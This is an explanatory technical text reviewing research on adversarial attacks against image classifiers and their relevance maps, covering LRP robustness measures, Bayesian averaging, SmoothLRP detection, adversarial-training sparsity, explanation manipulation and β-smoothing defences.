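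In 2020, Klawikowska, Mikołajczyk and Grochowski made a similar comparison with LRP in *Explainable AI for Inspecting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, using a VGG16 network that classifies images as cats or dogs. The one-pixel attack concentrated relevance on the changed pixel, and FGSM almost reversed the map's colours. With only two classes, evidence for "cat" is evidence against "dog", so the change of label may explain much of the reversal. They suggest using such differences between the maps to identify the type of attack, but call their results preliminary.

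Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the change. They take the k% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance before and after the attack, and compute the share that appears in both sets:

robustness = |Top_k(before) ∩ Top_k(after)| / |Top_k(before)|.

For an MNIST digit, the top 20% is about 157 pixels. If 94 of them are still in the top 20% after the attack, the robustness is 0.6. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.2 by chance. The measure ignores signs, so a map in which every relevance changes sign would score 1.

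Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In ordinary networks, the most relevant pixels changed considerably even when the attack failed and the class probabilities hardly changed. The maps were about as fragile for images that resisted the attack as for images that didn't, so a changed map in these networks is poor evidence that the label has changed.

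Maps from Bayesian networks were much more stable. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. The prediction and the map are averages over many networks drawn from this distribution, up to 100 in these tests. The maps were more stable with the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules, and under attacks aimed directly at the map. Adversarially trained networks had less stable maps than Bayesian ones.

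The explanation Carbone and colleagues give is that real images make up only a small part of all possible pixel combinations. Suppose the second and third pixels are equal in every training image. The scores

5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ and 5x₁ + 11x₂ − 13x₃

then agree on all the training data, but their gradients are (5, 1, −3) and (5, 11, −13). Training cannot choose between them, so a single network may end up with large gradients in directions that no real image varies in. Averaging over many networks cancels these arbitrary parts.

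The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and unlimited data. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest, and the researchers did not try ImageNet because Bayesian training would have taken too much compute.

### Detecting attacks from unstable relevance

In 2021, Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, in *SmoothLRP*, averaged LRP maps over 50 copies of an image with random noise added. The averaging makes the maps less noisy. To detect attacks and restore labels, however, they used the variance of the relevances:

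1. Compute how much each pixel's relevance varies across the 50 copies.
2. Average these variances over the image, and treat the image as attacked if the result exceeds a threshold.
3. Turn the 1,000 pixels with the highest variance white, and repeat until the label changes.

The idea is that an adversarial change is finely tuned, so random noise disrupts it. Raulf and colleagues attacked 300 ImageNet photographs with PGD and fooled a VGG16 network on 253 of them. They set the detection threshold using 20 other images, and it caught 138 of these 253 photographs (55%). Whitening pixels restored the correct label for 44 of the 253 (17%).

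The researchers do not report how many unaltered photographs exceeded the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Nor did they test the method against an attacker who knows about it. The map may be unnecessary, because the network's predictions also varied more across noisy copies of attacked images. A detector could measure that variation without computing relevance, but the researchers did not compare the two approaches.

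*PASA* (2024) detects attacks from the sensitivity of both the prediction and the attribution, and *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps* (2022) detects them from maps of the features that the network responds to.

An attacker who knows that a detector compares maps can include the map in the attack's loss:

L = loss for the wrong label + λ · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖².

Here h is the map, and λ sets the weight on preserving it. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) cites a 2020 demonstration of attacks that fool the classifier and its explanation together, on four explanation methods. A detector's success against ordinary PGD is therefore weak evidence that it would detect an attacker who also controls the map.

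### Training on altered images

*CHALLENGER* instead uses relevance during training. In each batch, it leaves half the images unchanged, adds a fixed amount to selected pixel values in a quarter, and subtracts a fixed amount from selected pixel values in the remaining quarter. It selects the values with either the highest or the lowest relevance for a class chosen at random from the network's top few predictions.

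This helped most when training data were scarce. With only 30 MNIST training digits, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 71.1%, compared with a rise from 80.0% to 81.1% on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Altering randomly chosen values brought little or no benefit, so the relevance scores contributed to the improvement.

All these accuracies are for unaltered test data. The researchers never attacked the trained networks, so their results support *CHALLENGER* as a way to improve accuracy but not as a defence.

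Klawikowska and colleagues tested a defence by retraining their network on attacked images. On a test set of 2,000 clean and 940 FGSM images, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 84.2%. After similar retraining against the one-pixel attack, the LRP map in their example no longer highlighted the changed pixel. But they had generated the attacked test images for the original network, and an attacker who knew about the retraining would generate new ones.

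### Why adversarial training makes gradient maps sparse

Adversarial training also makes the gradient maps of unaltered images sparse. Most values are close to zero, and the rest often follow the object's outline. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes the sparsity to the L∞ budget that such training normally uses.

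With such a budget, as in the fast gradient sign method, the damage to a linear score grows with the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is the L1 norm of the score's gradient, so adversarial training favors networks with a small gradient L1 norm. Penalties on the L1 norm tend to set weaker weights to exactly zero.

For example, suppose two pixels have values of 1 and 0.8, and their weighted sum has to equal 2. The table compares two ways of achieving this.

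| Weights | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (1.22, 0.98) | 2.20 | 1.56 |

An L1 penalty favours the first solution, which ignores the weaker pixel, while an L2 penalty favours the second, which uses both.

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow, and the attack budget and weight penalty shrink at suitable rates, training selects a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among those, favours one with a small average L1 gradient norm and low complexity. The proof covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for certain loss functions.

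Adversarial training also lowered the L1 norm in deeper networks, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, and increased the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold. That share would also rise if all the gradients shrank, so the researchers measured Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on the overall size of the gradient. It increased too. Training against L2 attacks did not increase Hoyer sparsity, which supports the explanation based on the L∞ budget.

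A sparse map is easier to read but not necessarily stable. Carbone and colleagues found that the LRP maps of adversarially trained networks still changed considerably under attack.

### Keeping the label and replacing the map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can give an image almost any relevance map without changing its label. The attacker chooses a target map h_t, such as the map of another photograph, and uses gradient descent to minimise

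L = ‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps the network's outputs g close to their original values, and γ sets the balance between the two.

This needs the gradient of the map, and for maps based on gradients that means a second derivative. In a ReLU network the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the attacker no direction. Dombrowski and colleagues solved this by temporarily replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus:

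softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)).

The larger β is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. After a few thousand steps, they tested the altered image on the original ReLU network.

They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods on VGG-16. The methods included gradient × input, integrated gradients, and LRP with the z^B rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule in the others. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. In another, the map spelled out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The changes to the photographs were hardly visible, every predicted label stayed the same, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

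LRP with the z⁺ rule hardly responds to the choice of class in a deep network, but an attacker can still change its map from a dog to a cat's outline. This is possible because the way LRP divides relevance depends on the activations in every layer, and small changes to the pixels can alter those activations.

### How the gradient can jump while the score stays the same

The score of a ReLU network is continuous, but its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. In the three-pixel network from the earlier sections, for example, the second hidden neuron, h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃), is barely active for the first image in the table and off for the second. The images are only 0.045 apart in L2 distance, and both score exactly 4.

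| Image | Score | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient with softplus, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.53, 0.51) | 4 | (5, 1, −3) | (5, 0.53, −1.53) | (4.04, 1.26, −2.28) |
| (1, 0.49, 0.49) | 4 | (4, 2, −2) | (4, 0.98, −0.98) | (4.02, 1.27, −2.26) |

The second pixel becomes slightly darker, but its relevance under gradient × input nearly doubles. A large network has many neurons close to switching on or off, and an attacker can search for a combination of switches that produces the desired map.

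Dombrowski and colleagues describe the cause geometrically. All images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way. They prove that for a softplus network, the change in the direction of the gradient is at most

β · C · d,

where d is the distance travelled along the surface and C depends on the weights. A smaller β makes the surface smoother and lowers the limit.

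Their remedy, β-smoothing, follows from this bound. The network still classifies with ReLUs, but the program replaces them with softplus, at a β of about 1, to compute the map. In the last column of the table, the two gradients are almost identical. On the manipulated photographs, smoothing recovered maps close to the originals for all six methods. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

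They also tested an attacker who knows about the smoothing and targets the smoothed map directly. Smoothed maps were substantially harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, but not immune. The drawback is that a smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that produced the label.

### Falsifying maps without the weights

Dombrowski and colleagues' attack requires the network's weights, but AttaXAI, by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, needs only the network's outputs and the relevance map for each image it submits. It minimises nearly the same loss, but estimates by trial how to change the image to reduce that loss. In each round, it makes randomly changed copies of the image, scores them and shifts the image towards the changes that worked best.

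They ran the attack on 100 pairs of images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, with 50,000 queries per image. No labels changed, and the maps came to resemble the target maps for all five explanation methods, including LRP. The plain gradient was the easiest to falsify. On VGG16 with ImageNet, guided backpropagation was about ten times as resistant as the other methods, measured by the remaining distance to the target map.

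On the same network, increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 50,000 reduced the distance to the target map by only about a third, while the measured change to the image more than tripled. A service could make this attack much harder by limiting queries or not returning maps to its users.

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, need no search at all. For a photograph of a dog that the network considers second most likely to be a cat, their attack works as follows:

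1. Choose an image that the network very confidently labels "cat".
2. Compute its map and select the colour values with the highest positive scores.
3. Blend these values into the same positions in the dog photograph, with a weight α:

x′ = (1 − α) · x_dog + α · x_cat.

The aim is to disrupt the original map rather than produce a particular new one. Pesce and colleagues tested three explanation methods on ImageNet, but not LRP. The next table gives their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, one of the three, at α = 0.06. The change in the map is the sum of absolute differences as a percentage of the original map's total, so two maps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%. The baseline adds random noise instead.

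| Network | Share of positive values used | Map change, EXIAA | Map change, noise | Confidence change, EXIAA | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 79.5% | 66.0% | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 45.4% | 21.6% | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 109.3% | 56.3% | 2.41 | 0.46 |
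| ViT-B16 | 40% | 144.3% | 82.1% | 4.26 | 0.91 |

On the vision transformer, the attack disrupts the map roughly twice as much as noise does. On ResNet-18 it has little advantage over noise, and with 1% of the values it disrupts the map less. It also changes the network's confidence and the look of the image more than noise does.

In the 10% setting, random noise that hardly affects the prediction changes the ResNet-18 relevance map by about half. An attack detector that reacts to map changes of this size could raise false alarms for any grainy photograph.

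### Relying on a clean-looking map

Even when a map neatly covers the object, the image may have been altered or the label may be wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues could alter an image so that it produced a map they had chosen. After a PGD attack, the Grad-CAM map for the wrong label can cover much the same region as the original map did for the right one.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that someone who trains a network can also manipulate its explanations while keeping its behaviour on real data. For example, the two linear scores above are equal for every image whose second and third pixels are equal, so an owner who wants to hide the network's reliance on the first pixel could publish the version with the gradient (5, 11, −13). Smoothing does not prevent this, because that score has no kinks to smooth.

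Passing a detector's test is only limited evidence that an image is clean. Suppose 1% of images are adversarial, and a detector catches 55% of them, as SmoothLRP did, with no false alarms. About 1 in 220 of the images that pass would still be adversarial, compared with 1 in 100 before the test. If the attackers knew about the detector, the improvement could be even smaller.

A clean map is more informative when the user trusts both the network and the source of the image. It can then show which region the score depends on, within the limits of the chosen rule. If the source is doubtful, the user can compute a second map with β-smoothing, which takes only one extra forward and backward pass. If the two maps highlight different objects, the user has reason to suspect manipulation. Matching maps don't rule it out, because the attacker could have targeted both.
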